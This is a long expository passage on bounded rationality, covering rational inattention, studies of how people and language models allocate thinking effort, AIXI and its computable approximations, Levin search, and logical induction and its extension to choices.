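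Economists who assume that people use the best decision procedure seem to ignore that people who cannot find the best action may not be able to find the best procedure either. Lipman's answer starts with the set of actions, adds every procedure for choosing among them, then every procedure for choosing among those procedures, and so on. Even infinitely many levels may not be enough, because a procedure could use a computation from the first level, then one from the second, and so on forever. No finite level contains such a procedure. Lipman proved that the construction reaches a fixed point if it continues far enough beyond the finite levels and no single computation can reveal too much. At the fixed point, the agent's options already include every way of improving its view of those options. The agent takes whichever option it perceives as best, without having to think through the levels.

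The theorem shows that one can describe an agent as both limited and optimal without contradiction, but its standard of rationality is very weak. Lipman takes the agent's perceptions as given and acknowledges that they may be seriously flawed. Even the earlier gambler, who was sure of a digit of π for no reason, would meet this standard. The proof also does not show how to construct the fixed point for a particular problem.

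A more practical response is to fix the policy in advance, as the designer of the mail sorter does. Another is to let the agent learn from experience which computations tend to be useful. Some automated machine learning tools do something similar. Hüllermeier and colleagues describe one that starts with methods that worked well on earlier data sets. Both approaches end the regress, but the agent can waste time or stop too early on problems unlike those its policy was designed for or learned from.

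### Putting a price on information

Some economists model limited thinking without describing individual computations. They charge the agent for the information it uses, an approach they call rational inattention. In the version that Bhandari (2026) presents in *Choice at Finite Capacity*, the agent has a default probability p₀(a) of taking each action, which represents habit. It can change these probabilities to p(a), but it pays for the change. The agent maximizes

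Σₐ p(a) U(a) − (1/β) Σₐ p(a) log( p(a) / p₀(a) ).

The first sum is expected utility. The second, the relative entropy, measures how far the agent has moved from its habits, and 1/β is the price per unit. The solution is

p(a) ∝ p₀(a) × exp(β U(a)).

For two actions with utilities 1 and 0 and equal default probabilities, the agent chooses the better one 73% of the time when β = 1 and 99.3% of the time when β = 5. Choosing it every time would be a mistake at β = 1, because the agent's utility after subtracting the information penalty would be 0.31, compared with 0.62 for the 73% policy and 0.5 for tossing a coin. A strong default can also outweigh utility. If the agent takes the worse action 90% of the time by default, it chooses the better one only 23% of the time at β = 1, but 94% of the time at β = 5. As β grows without limit, the agent becomes a perfect maximizer, and as β approaches zero,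 it follows its defaults.

Bhandari applies the formula to consumers with limited budgets. When the price of a good rises and a consumer receives enough extra income to make up for it, the consumer buys no more of the good on average, and usually less. Economists normally derive this law from rational choice, but Bhandari's proof requires only the exponential formula and holds even if U has nothing to do with what the consumer wants. Buying patterns that obey the law are therefore weak evidence that consumers are rational.

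The model is simple and avoids the regress because it leaves out the work of thinking. The penalty depends on how much the agent's behavior changes, not on how much computation it takes to work out which change to make. For example, a binary digit of π carries at most one bit of information, so the tenth digit and the 10¹⁰⁰th digit would have the same penalty, although the first takes a moment to compute and the second is infeasible to compute. Models of this kind are better suited to agents that have trouble noticing or remembering things than to agents that have trouble calculating.

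### Do people think longer when it is worthwhile?

People's thinking is hard to observe, so in *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning*, Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022) had participants plan a series of moves by clicking on possible future states to see what they were worth. The order of the clicks, and when participants stopped, showed how they planned. The researchers compared this behavior across four experiments with a model of optimal planning under limited resources and with several simple heuristics. Participants adapted their strategies to the problem in ways broadly consistent with the optimal model, which described them better than any single heuristic. They also departed from the model systematically, perhaps because of mental limits that it omitted.

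In *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation*, Russek, Acosta-Kane and colleagues (2025) studied more than 12 million games. For each position, they used the chess program Stockfish to find the best move according to a very shallow search and according to a search 15 moves deep, counting each player's moves separately. The benefit of computation is how much the deep search's move raises the player's chance of winning over the shallow search's move, as estimated by the deep search. It is zero if both searches give the same move.

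Players took longer to move when the benefit was larger. As the benefit rose from 0 to 0.4, the average time per move increased by about 0.67 seconds in one-minute games and 6.7 seconds in ten-minute games. The pattern held for all 11 time limits and was somewhat stronger in better players. It was weak for individual moves, with correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.2, so most of the variation in thinking time had other causes.

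Players cannot know in advance what a deep search will find, so Russek and colleagues also estimated the expected benefit of searching, treating the result as uncertain. The expected benefit predicted thinking time better than the actual benefit did. Like an agent guided by the value of computation, players thought longer when several moves might have turned out to be best, even if a deep search would only have confirmed the obvious move.

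Russek and colleagues measured the downside of thinking longer by how much a player's chance of winning fell as the clock ran down. Each further second lowered that chance by more than the one before, and the drop was larger when little time remained. A policy that weighed these drops against the benefits of thinking reproduced the general pattern of people's thinking times. But the policy played faster and faster as the clock ran down, while people were slowest in the middle of their available time. The researchers suggest that players may have prepared their opening moves, which would make early thinking less useful than estimated from Stockfish's searches.

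### Do language models?

Reasoning language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in those steps is a rough measure of how much they think. Companies usually let the user choose the level of effort. *Exstill* (2026) reports that raising the effort setting from 25 to 100 on one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, improved its average score on eight reasoning tests from 67.1% to 76.3% and used about 2.5 times as many tokens. Whether the improvement is worth the extra tokens depends on the user and the question. *When2Think* (2026) found that reducing computation saves effort on easy problems but lowers accuracy on hard ones if it is reduced too far.

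*Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can decide for themselves how long to think. Seven models from the Qwen and DeepSeek families took mathematics exams of 5, 10 or 20 questions, with a single token budget for each exam. The models could see how many points each question was worth, and could skip questions or answer them in any order.

The models mostly worked through the questions in the order given. In exams with 20 questions, later questions got much less thought (the correlation between a question's position and the tokens used on it was −0.48). The correlation between tokens and points was only 0.11. Harder questions got more tokens in short exams, but this effect weakened as the exams grew longer. In one set of ten-question exams, the models used 32% of their tokens on questions they had answered incorrectly even when given each one alone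 with a budget of up to 40,960 tokens. Some of this use may have been reasonable, because the failures weren't knowable beforehand.

Changing the order of the questions gives better evidence that the models allocate tokens poorly. When easy questions were worth the most, moving the hard ones to the front lowered the scores of the two strongest models by 16 to 19 points. On 20-question exams, all seven models scored lower with a shared budget than when they answered each question separately with an equal share of the tokens, by an average of 5 points. Telling the models to plan their token use raised the share of questions that the five smaller ones seriously attempted from 40% to 54%, but the points each question was worth still had little effect on how they allocated tokens.

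Training can improve how a model divides its effort between separate problems. In *Learning When to Think*, Kassenaar, Yang and François-Lavet (2026) trained a small model to begin each answer by choosing minimal, short or long reasoning. Its average answer length fell by 41%, from 4,796 to 2,811 tokens. Its brief answers were more accurate than its long ones, which suggests it had learned to recognize easier problems.

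Other researchers have added a separate step in which an AI agent considers what to work on next. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) reports that, at the main budget settings, this step improved results in every comparison across three leading models and four tests. The agents also used more of their budget, so some of the gain may come from thinking more.

*Do AI Agents Know When a Task Is Simple?* (Yin and Feng, 2026) describes a software-editing agent that spent several minutes rereading a website's files before replacing a single icon. Yin and Feng propose a method that quickly estimates what the task requires, tries the smallest plan that might work, and looks further only if a check fails. In a simulation of 121 editing tasks, this method succeeded as often as the most reliable alternative, at 85% lower cost. The simulation assumed that every agent was equally able to make the edits,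 so it measured only how much the agents read first. In a smaller test with a real language model, Yin and Feng found the same kind of waste, but less of it.

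## Can a computable agent approximate an ideal one?

To judge whether more thinking is worthwhile, an agent already needs probabilities and a way to improve them. One approach is to define the best possible agent with unlimited computation, then look for programs that come close to it. The best-known such ideal is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000 and explained at length in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003).

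### AIXI

In each cycle of interaction with its environment, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a numerical reward. It is not told how its environment works, so it treats every computable environment as possible. Each possible environment is a program for a fixed reference machine, and a program ℓ bits long gets an initial weight of 2^(−ℓ). A 10-bit program therefore starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 20-bit one. This weighting comes from a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964.

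AIXI discards programs that contradict what it has seen. If only two remained, one of 10 bits and one of 13 bits, they would have probabilities of 8/9 and 1/9. AIXI then follows the policy π that maximizes

V(π) = Σ w(ν) × V(π, ν),

where w(ν) is the current weight of environment ν and V(π, ν) is the total reward the policy can expect there. As *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains, one proposed measure of intelligence is an agent's expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights. AIXI gets the highest possible score by definition.

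The definition ignores running time. Hutter illustrates this with RSA encryption, which protects messages with a public number that is the product of two secret primes. AIXI would need very little experience to read such messages, because "factor the public number, then decrypt" is a short program. Factoring a large number can take an impractically long time, but AIXI gets the result at once, just as a logically omniscient agent knows every digit of π.

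No program can carry out AIXI's calculation. The calculation depends on what every possible environment program outputs, and some programs run forever without producing anything. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all such programs.

### Levin search

The computable approximations to AIXI build on the simpler idea of trying every program. In 1973, Leonid Levin described a way to do this for problems whose solutions are easy to check, such as factoring a number. Levin search runs all programs in parallel, gives each program of ℓ bits a fraction 2^(−ℓ) of the time, and checks every output until it finds a correct one. If some program of ℓ bits solves the problem in T steps, including the check, the search takes at most 2^ℓ × T steps. A 20-bit program that needs 1,000 steps therefore guarantees a solution within about a billion steps, even if nobody knew the program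 existed.

The factor 2^ℓ does not depend on the input's size, so Levin search is as fast as the best program up to a constant factor. But that constant doubles with each bit of the program's length. Finding a 100-bit solver, about 12 characters of text, could take 10³³ steps, or 40 million years on a machine performing 10¹⁸ steps a second.

Knowing part of the answer reduces the search just as quickly. *From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) describes a procedure that searches for a secret string by testing every possibility in order. It may need 1,048,576 tests to find a 20-bit string, but at most 1,024 if it is given the first ten bits.

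### The "fastest" algorithm

Levin search is of little use when checking an answer takes about as long as finding it. In *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002), the example is multiplying two large matrices, for which Hutter knew of no check quicker than the multiplication. His algorithm looks for proofs instead of checking outputs. It starts from any program that solves the problem, however slowly, and divides its time between three tasks:

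- 10% goes to listing all proofs in a formal logic. The algorithm looks for proofs that some program p always gives the same output as the original and takes at most t(x) steps on input x.
- 10% goes to calculating these time bounds for the current input.
- 80% goes to running the program with the lowest bound found so far. The algorithm regularly stops and switches to the best program available, doubling the time allowed at each attempt.

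Hutter proved that the total time is at most

5 × t(x) + d × (time needed to calculate t(x)) + c

for every program p that has such a proof. The constants c and d depend on p but not on the input. Finding the proof takes the same time whether the matrices are small or large, so for large enough inputs the search hardly matters and only the factor of 5 remains.

An input that is "large enough" is far larger than any real one. The constant c is roughly 40 × 2^(L+1) × L², where L is the length of the proof in bits. A proof of 1,000 bits, about two lines of text, makes c about 10³⁰⁹ steps. The ordinary method of multiplying two n × n matrices takes fewer than 2n³ steps, so the search would be slower unless the matrices had nearly 10¹⁰³ rows. Hutter calls the bounds on his constants "tremendous" and presents the result partly as a warning about mathematical notation that hides constants.

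The algorithm is measured only against programs that have proofs of correctness and speed. Manuel Blum showed in the 1960s, with his speed-up theorem, that some problems have no fastest program, only an endless sequence of longer and faster ones. The restriction to programs with proofs avoids this difficulty. Bounded optimality also avoids it, because it compares only the finitely many programs a machine can hold.

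### AIXItl

Hutter also looked for a computable version of AIXI. One option is to consider only environment programs of at most l bits that run in at most t steps, and to plan by examining every possible future. This takes about 2^l times as long as exhaustive planning in a known environment. Hutter rejected the approach because it guarantees only that the agent does as well as an exhaustive planner. In chess, an exhaustive planner limited to a reasonable amount of time plays very poorly.

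His alternative, AIXItl, searches through programs for the agent instead. In each cycle, a candidate program outputs an action and a claim about how much reward it will collect. A program could get itself chosen by exaggerating, so AIXItl accepts only programs with a proof that they never claim more than their true expected reward, as AIXI would calculate it. The procedure is:

1. Before acting, examine every string of a chosen length P and keep each program that one of these strings proves never to overrate itself.
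2. Discard programs longer than l bits.
3. In each cycle, run every remaining program for up to t steps. If a program has not answered by then, set its claim to zero.
4. Take the action recommended by the program with the highest claim, observe the result, and return to step 3.

Each decision takes on the order of t × 2^l steps, or about a billion if l is 20 and t is 1,000. The preparation takes on the order of P² × 2^P steps. Hutter expects proofs to be much longer than the programs they are about, so the preparation would normally take far longer than all the decisions that follow.

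Hutter proved that AIXItl's claim is always at least as high as that of any program within the limits that has a short enough proof. AIXItl may still collect less reward than some of these programs. Suppose program A would earn 7 but can justify a claim of only 5, B would earn 6 and can justify 6, and C would earn 9 but can justify nothing. AIXItl follows B because B has the highest justified claim. A chess program whose strength is evident only from its results would be in C's position. Hutter doubts that sophisticated programs can make good decisions without anything like a justification, but he concedes that turning the justification into a proven estimate might take unreasonably long. AIXItl may also switch programs halfway through a plan, which Hutter compares to taking over another player's chess game.

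### Can a program converge on AIXI's choices?

A weaker aim is to find a program that keeps revising its answer and eventually settles on the right one. A function is limit computable if some program produces a sequence of guesses that converges to the correct value. For example, whether a given program ever stops is limit computable. One can guess "no" while the program runs and change the guess to "yes" if it stops. The guess changes at most once, but while it is "no", there is no general way to tell whether it will change.

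Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, argue that an ideal agent must be at least limit computable to be useful as a guide to practical research. They prove that AIXI, as originally defined with an unlimited future, is not limit computable. One reason is that two actions may have exactly the same value. No finite calculation can always establish such a tie, so successive guesses at the best action may alternate forever. The other reason is that the original formula assumes the environment program will keep producing output forever, which is harder to determine than whether a program stops. Leike and Hutter remove both problems by using a different formula for future rewards and accepting any action within a small margin ε of the best. The resulting agent is limit computable.

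This approximates the ideal, but the agent may take arbitrarily long to get within ε of the best action, and it can never determine whether it has done so.

### Learning to act optimally

Even an ideal agent has to learn about its environment before it can act well. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, defined two standards for an agent that could face any deterministic computable environment. It is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the difference between its expected future reward and the best achievable shrinks to zero. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average difference over its lifetime shrinks to zero, so it can keep making serious mistakes as long as they become rare.

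No deterministic computable agent meets even the weak standard. The proof constructs an environment that runs the agent's program to predict its next action, then gives a reward of 0 for that action and 1 for any other. The agent always receives 0, while another policy could receive 1 every time. Choosing at random does not solve the problem if the agent's probabilities are computable. With two actions, the environment can calculate which one the agent is less likely to take and reward only that one, so the agent receives about half the maximum reward at best. The environment needs only slightly more computation than the agent, because it has to simulate the agent and then assign the reward.

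An agent with more computational power can be weakly asymptotically optimal, and *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (2015) describes one that is limit-computable. A computable environment cannot calculate what this agent will do, so it cannot be designed to defeat the agent in the same way.

Lattimore and Hutter also proved that no deterministic agent is strongly asymptotically optimal, however much it computes, if the rule it uses to discount future rewards is computable. In one environment, "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" always gives 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop choosing "down" many times in a row. A second environment is the same except that, from that time on, it gives a reward of 1 for every "down" that follows a long enough run of them. The agent never tries such a run, so it never discovers the higher reward and always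 falls short of the best policy by at least 1/4.

An agent that explores at random can avoid this trap. For example, if it explores with probability 1/t at step t, it explores less and less often but never stops. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, constructed an agent that is more likely to explore when it expects to learn more, and that sometimes follows a multi-step exploration plan. They proved that it is strongly asymptotically optimal in every computable environment, including random ones, as long as it does not become ever more farsighted. The agent is not computable, because it uses the same kind of beliefs as AIXI.

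Asymptotic optimality also does not rule out disaster. Lattimore and Hutter point out that if an agent's exploration traps it in a state with no rewards, the agent counts as optimal from then on, because no policy could do better there.

### Which reference machine?

AIXI's initial weights depend on the machine that runs the environment programs. Changing to another universal machine alters the length of the shortest program for any environment by at most a fixed number of bits. This is usually harmless for an agent that only predicts, because its beliefs don't affect which data it receives, and the data eventually correct its errors. But AIXI's actions affect which data it sees, so a bad initial belief can prevent it from ever getting the evidence against that belief.

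*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes the dogmatic prior, under which AIXI is almost certain that it will receive zero reward forever if it departs from an arbitrary policy. Seven extra bits are enough to produce this prior. Suppose the machine reads seven bits before each environment program. If all seven are 0, it runs the program normally. Otherwise, it runs the same program but gives zero reward forever once AIXI departs from the policy. AIXI then initially assigns probability 127/128 to this punishment, so departing is worth at most 1/128 of the maximum reward. If the expected reward from following the policy is always higher than that, AIXI never departs. The two versions of each environment look identical as long as AIXI follows the policy, so its belief in the punishment never weakens.

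Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, concludes that measures of intelligence based on such weights are entirely subjective. Hutter had also defended AIXI as Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. But Leike proved that every policy is Pareto optimal when the environments include all computable ones, because for any two policies that behave differently, some environment gives the first more reward than the second.

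Leike's thesis also offers a partial remedy called Thompson sampling. The agent picks an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts for a while as if it were the real one, and then picks again. This agent is weakly asymptotically optimal even with a bad reference machine, as long as every environment has some weight, though the machine still affects how long learning takes.

### Agents that model each other

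AIXI considers only computable environments, but AIXI itself is not computable, so its hypotheses don't include an environment that contains another AIXI. Agents with limited computation have a similar problem. If a player considers every opponent that takes up to t steps per move, working out the best response to all of them may take more than t steps, and an equally capable opponent would then be outside the set. Game theorists call this the grain of truth problem, because each player's beliefs must give at least some probability to what the others actually do.

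*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) solves the grain of truth problem with a reflective oracle. Programs can query the oracle about how likely a program is to produce a certain output, even if that program also queries the oracle. The oracle avoids contradictions by answering at random when necessary. For example, a program could query whether it is more likely to output 1 than 0, then output 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". Any fixed answer would be wrong, so the oracle answers "yes" half the time. The program then outputs 1 half the time, and neither answer is false.

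With such an oracle, there is a set of strategies that includes every computable strategy and the best responses to any reasonable beliefs about the set. Wyeth and colleagues proved that players with these beliefs converge to an approximate Nash equilibrium in a known repeated game. Players who do not know the game can also converge to one by using Thompson sampling. The oracle and the strategies are limit computable, so real programs can approximate them but cannot determine how good the approximation is at any given time.

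Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, used the same oracle for AIQI, an agent that doesn't model its environment. AIQI considers many possible rules for predicting how much reward will follow each of its actions. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward and sometimes explores at random. Its future rewards depend on its own later choices, so one of the rules has to predict AIQI's behavior correctly, which the oracle makes possible. Kim and Lee proved that AIQI can get as close to strong asymptotic optimality as one likes. They also ran experiments with a computable approximation.

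### What is "optimal up to a constant" worth?

Asymptotic bounded optimality also ignores constant factors, but Russell and Subramanian's universal program needs a machine only four times faster. By contrast, the factor 2^ℓ in Levin search has no upper limit, because it grows with the length ℓ of the program to be found. With a budget of 10¹⁸ steps, the search is guaranteed to find a solver that takes 1,000 steps only if the solver is at most 49 bits long, or about six characters, and a budget a thousand times larger raises that limit by only ten bits.

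These guarantees are therefore almost no help in choosing which agent to build for a real budget. A search that starts with a good library of methods and one that starts with none can both be optimal up to a constant, although only the first may finish within the budget. Logical inductors have a similar weakness, since their guarantees also hold only in the limit. Hutter argued in 2003 that his work had reduced AI to "(mere) computational questions". That was progress in defining the problem, but those questions are most of the difficulty for an agent with a limited budget.

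The theorems can still suggest useful methods. Hutter notes that researchers have applied Levin search successfully when they used it carefully. The freedom to choose the reference machine, which allows a dogmatic prior, also lets a designer build in knowledge by picking a machine on which programs likely to be useful are short. Each bit cut from a program's length halves the search.

Sunehag argues that AIXI leaves out much of what makes a limited agent capable, because an agent with free computation has no reason to save its results. Saved results help, for example, in predicting a row of cells that each contain 0 or 1. At every step, each cell is replaced by the sum of itself and its right-hand neighbor, with 1 + 1 counted as 0. Simulating every step to find one cell's value after 1,024 steps takes 524,800 updates. But that value is always the sum of the cell's starting value and the starting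 value of the cell 1,024 places to its right, so an agent that has stored this rule only has to look up two numbers and add them. Discovering the rule also takes work, but the agent only has to do it once.

Sunehag proposes comparing systems by the results they can achieve with each amount of work, given the same amount of outside help. One system has a better "grasp" of a task than another if it never needs more work to reach a level of performance the other can reach, and sometimes needs less. This standard counts every step, including constants. But it often can't rank two systems, because one may be better on a small budget and the other on a large one.

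## What does it mean to be unexploitable by every efficient strategy?

The approximations to AIXI start from an ideal agent. Another approach tests an agent against strategies that have a limited computational budget. The agent passes if no such strategy can keep making money by betting against its beliefs, or be shown to reliably earn more by choosing differently. Logical induction applies this test to beliefs, and a later theory by Oesterheld and colleagues applies it to choices.

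### Weakening the Dutch book argument

A Dutch book is a set of bets that together lose the agent money whatever happens. Suppose an agent would pay 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if it rains tomorrow, and another 0.60 for a ticket that pays 1 if it does not. A bookmaker who sells it both tickets collects 1.20 and pays out 1, for a guaranteed profit of 0.20. In the 1920s and 1930s, Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti used such arguments to support the laws of probability.

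The rain bookmaker only has to notice that the two tickets cover every possibility. Other Dutch books rely on facts that are harder to work out. For example, a bookmaker who knows a remote digit of π can take the winning side of a bet on it. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, credit the philosopher Ellery Eells with observing that an agent must be logically omniscient to be safe from every such bookmaker. Eells and Hacking both called for a weaker requirement.

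Logical induction weakens the requirement by restricting the bookmakers to efficient programs and allowing losses that stay below some limit. Restricting the bookmakers would not be enough on its own, because an efficient program can have any particular fact built in, even the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of π, and no realistic agent could price every ticket correctly against all such programs. But each program can hold only finitely many such facts, so it can win only a limited amount from them. To win without limit, it has to compute some pattern that the agent keeps missing.

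### Beliefs as market prices

Garrabrant and colleagues treat a reasoner's probabilities as prices in a market. Every sentence φ in a formal language has a share, worth $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. On day n, the reasoner sets a price Pₙ(φ) between 0 and 1 for each sentence, and has to buy or sell shares at that price. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover keeps adding to a list of proven sentences. The reasoner should find good prices for sentences long before the prover proves or disproves them.

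A trader is a program that produces a trading strategy each day. The strategy is a formula for how many shares of each sentence to buy or sell, given all the prices so far. An efficient trader takes time polynomial in n to write down its strategy for day n. One trader compares the price of φ with the price of "not not φ", which means the same thing. If φ is cheaper by 4 cents, the trader buys 0.04 shares of φ and sells 0.04 shares of "not not φ".

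Garrabrant and colleagues judge a trader by the value of its cash and shares in every plausible world. A world assigns true or false to each sentence, and it is plausible if the sentences proven so far do not rule it out. A trader exploits the market if its net worth, across all days and all plausible worlds, never falls below some fixed amount but has no upper limit. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

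Suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one share a day. If the prover derives this sentence on day 10, the trader has risked less than $5 by then. From that day on, each share is worth $1 in every plausible world, so after n days the trader is ahead by n/2 dollars.

A trader can also profit from sentences that the prover never settles. Suppose that "φ or ψ" is provable but neither φ nor ψ is. A trader buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the prover proves "φ or ψ", at least one of the two is true in every plausible world, so the shares are together worth at least $10. If the prices stay the same, the trader can repeat this forever.

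The limit on the trader's losses excludes gamblers who double their stake after every loss, because they may lose an arbitrarily large amount before they win, even though they will probably win in the end.

### What unexploitable prices look like

Garrabrant and colleagues derive many properties of good reasoning from this one criterion. They usually describe a trader that would exploit any market without the property. For example, if the price of a sentence kept moving between 40 and 60 cents, a trader could buy at 40, sell at 60 and repeat, so every price must converge. Similar arguments show that the final prices obey the laws of probability. The final price of every theorem is $1, and if φ implies ψ, the final price of ψ is at least that of φ.

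A logical inductor learns patterns ahead of the prover, whereas a reasoner could get every theorem to $1 just by waiting for proofs. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2 but takes 2ⁿ steps on input n, and no proof of the general rule exists. For each input, running the program proves the claim "on input n, the output is 0, 1 or 2". The claim is quick to write down, so an efficient trader can buy the nth claim on day n whenever it is cheap, then wait for the proof. The price of the nth claim on day n must therefore approach $1 as n grows, even if the proof will not arrive until about day 2ⁿ. The prices of the three separate claims, that the output is 0, that it is 1 and that it is 2, must also approach a total of $1. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy learned to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of the earlier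 ones.

For remote digits of π, the criterion leads to the probability most people would expect, 10%. Consider a series of claims that the digit at a certain position is a 7, where the positions grow so fast that nobody can check the nth claim by day n. Suppose 10% of the claims are true, both in the whole series and in every infinite subseries that an efficient rule can pick out, even a rule that uses the market's prices. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a series pseudorandom and prove that the price of the nth claim on day n converges to 10 cents. If it stayed at 15 cents, a trader could sell a share of each claim and gain an average of 5 cents per share. This result fills the gap that Hacking's rule left before an agent finds a proof, but only in the long run and only for claims in such a series. Nobody has proved that the digits of π are this unpredictable.

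A logical inductor's prices can be correct and still look wrong for a long time. Suppose claims come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and every claim in a block is true if a remote digit of π chosen for that block is even, and false otherwise. Each new block makes up about 90% of all the claims so far, so the overall share of true claims keeps swinging up and down. If nobody can efficiently predict the digits, the inductor's prices still converge to 50 cents. Its record will usually look poor, even though no efficient rule could have done better.

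Sentences about the reasoner's own prices could cause a paradox. One example is "on day n, the price of this sentence is below 80 cents". At 70 cents the sentence is true and traders should buy it, while at 90 cents it is false and they should sell. A trader that could switch abruptly from buying to selling at exactly 80 cents would profit at any price. The rules prevent this by requiring each trader's orders to change continuously with the price, so a trader that buys at 79 cents and sells at 81 must do neither somewhere in between. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price converges to 80 cents, ending up so close that efficient traders cannot predict which side it will fall on. Logical inductors also come to trust their own later prices, except on paradoxical sentences like this one.

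Some true statements never reach a price of $1. If a program runs forever but no proof of this exists, the price of "this program stops" stays above some positive amount. Otherwise, a trader with $1 could buy one share when the price falls to 50 cents, another at 25 cents, another at 12.5 cents, and so on. If the price fell to zero, the trader would own an unlimited number of shares for no more than $1, and in some plausible world each share would be worth $1. But a logical inductor does learn not to expect the program to stop within any computable time limit. The price of "this program stops within f(n) steps" on day n falls to zero for every computable function f, however fast it grows.

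### Building a logical inductor

Garrabrant and colleagues construct a logical inductor from three procedures, which they call MarketMaker, Budgeter and TradingFirm.

MarketMaker looks for prices at which a single trader cannot gain. The proof that such prices exist uses a rule that raises each price by the number of shares the trader would buy at the current prices, or lowers it by the number the trader would sell, while keeping every price between $0 and $1. The trader's orders change continuously with the prices, so Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some set of prices unchanged. For example, if the trader orders 3 × (0.7 − p) shares of a sentence at price p, the rule leaves only $0.70 unchanged, and the trader orders nothing at that price. If the trader instead buys one share at any price, the rule leaves only $1 unchanged, and the trader pays $1 for a share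 that can never be worth more. The exact prices may be irrational, so MarketMaker tries one list of fractions after another until it finds prices at which the trader gains at most 2^(−n) dollars on day n. The trader therefore gains at most $1 in total over all days.

Budgeter takes any trader and a budget of b dollars and shrinks the trader's orders so that the trader can never lose more than b dollars in any plausible world. It leaves the orders unchanged if the trader would never have lost that much.

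TradingFirm combines all efficient traders into one. On day n it includes the first n traders on a list that contains every efficient trader. It runs each of them with every budget from $1 upward, because it has no way to tell how much a trader needs to risk. The kth trader with budget b gets a weight of 2^(−k−b). With these weights, the whole firm can never lose more than

Σₖ Σ_b 2^(−k−b) × b = 2 dollars.

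Each day, TradingFirm computes its combined strategy and MarketMaker sets prices in response. Suppose an efficient trader, kth on the list, exploited the resulting market. Some budget b would be large enough never to restrict it, so the firm would receive a fixed fraction, 2^(−k−b), of the trader's unlimited profit and lose at most $2 on everything else. The firm's profit would then also be unlimited. But MarketMaker keeps that profit below $1, so no efficient trader can exploit the market.

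The reasoner has little protection at any particular time, because the proof allows the kth trader with budget b to win up to 3 × 2^(k+b) dollars. With a budget of $5, that is about $98,000 for the tenth trader and about 10³² dollars for the hundredth. The limit doubles with each place on the list of traders, much as the running time of Levin search doubles with each bit of the program it is looking for.

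### From beliefs to choices

Oesterheld and colleagues report that choosing the option with the highest expected reward according to a logical inductor does not work, because it requires beliefs about what would happen if the agent chose differently. A bet on the reward an unchosen option would have given is never settled, so traders can't correct a bad price. Oesterheld and colleagues therefore use only the rewards that the agent actually receives in their own theory.

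In each round, the agent chooses from a set of options and estimates the reward, then receives a reward between 0 and 1. A hypothesis is a rule that gives, for each round, a recommended option and a promised reward for taking it. A boundedly rational inductive agent, or BRIA, must satisfy two conditions.

One condition is that the agent does not overestimate its rewards in the long run:

(1/T) × Σ (estimate − reward) ≤ 0 over the first T rounds, as T → ∞.

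The other condition is coverage. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate only finitely often, the agent can ignore it. If this happens infinitely often, the agent has to test the hypothesis by taking its recommended option in some rounds. The agent may keep rejecting the hypothesis only if its record,

Σ (reward − promise) over the test rounds,

falls without limit.

Each condition is easy to meet without the other. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, and one that always estimates 1 covers every hypothesis, because no promise can be higher. Meeting both is harder. If a hypothesis always delivers at least what it promises, its record never falls below zero, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least as high as the promise. The agent must then earn that much on average to avoid overestimating. For example, if a BRIA always has the option to decline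 all bets and keep a guaranteed sum, it ends up with at least that sum on average. In this sense, it avoids Dutch books in the long run.

Oesterheld and colleagues show that biased tests can mislead an agent that ignores promises and follows whichever hypothesis has earned the most per test. Suppose the agent can choose between 0.2 and 0.4 in odd rounds, and between 0.6 and 0.9 in even rounds. If it tests "take the larger number" only in odd rounds and "take the smaller number" only in even rounds, the first rule earns 0.4 per test and the second earns 0.6, so the agent prefers the worse rule. Promises solve the problem because "take the larger number" can promise exactly 0.4 in odd rounds and 0.9 in even rounds. Following the rule always earns the promised amount, so the agent cannot keep rejecting it.

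### The bet on π and the adversarial offer

The BRIA criterion settles the earlier bet on a binary digit of π if the agent faces the bet repeatedly. In round t, the agent can take 0.6 for certain or get 1 if the digit at position 2ᵗ is 1. The hypothesis that recommends taking the 0.6 and promises a reward of 0.6 is always accurate, so a BRIA must earn at least 0.6 on average. If the agent cannot predict the digits better than chance, betting on them earns only 0.5 on average, so it must take the certain 0.6 in nearly every round.

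If the certain payment is 0.4 instead, the agent must bet on the digit in nearly every round. The hypothesis "bet on the digit, and promise 0.49" earns about 0.5 per test, so its record improves by 0.01 per test on average and the agent cannot keep rejecting it. The same is true for promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on, so the agent must earn at least 0.5 on average. This argument assumes that the digits in the test rounds are no different from those in other rounds.

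The answer changes if the digits are predictable. Suppose an efficient hypothesis could compute each digit in time, bet on it whenever it is 1, and otherwise take the certain 0.6. It would promise 1 when it bets and 0.6 when it doesn't, and it would always earn what it promised. A BRIA that covers this hypothesis would have to earn about 0.8 on average, the same as someone who knew every digit.

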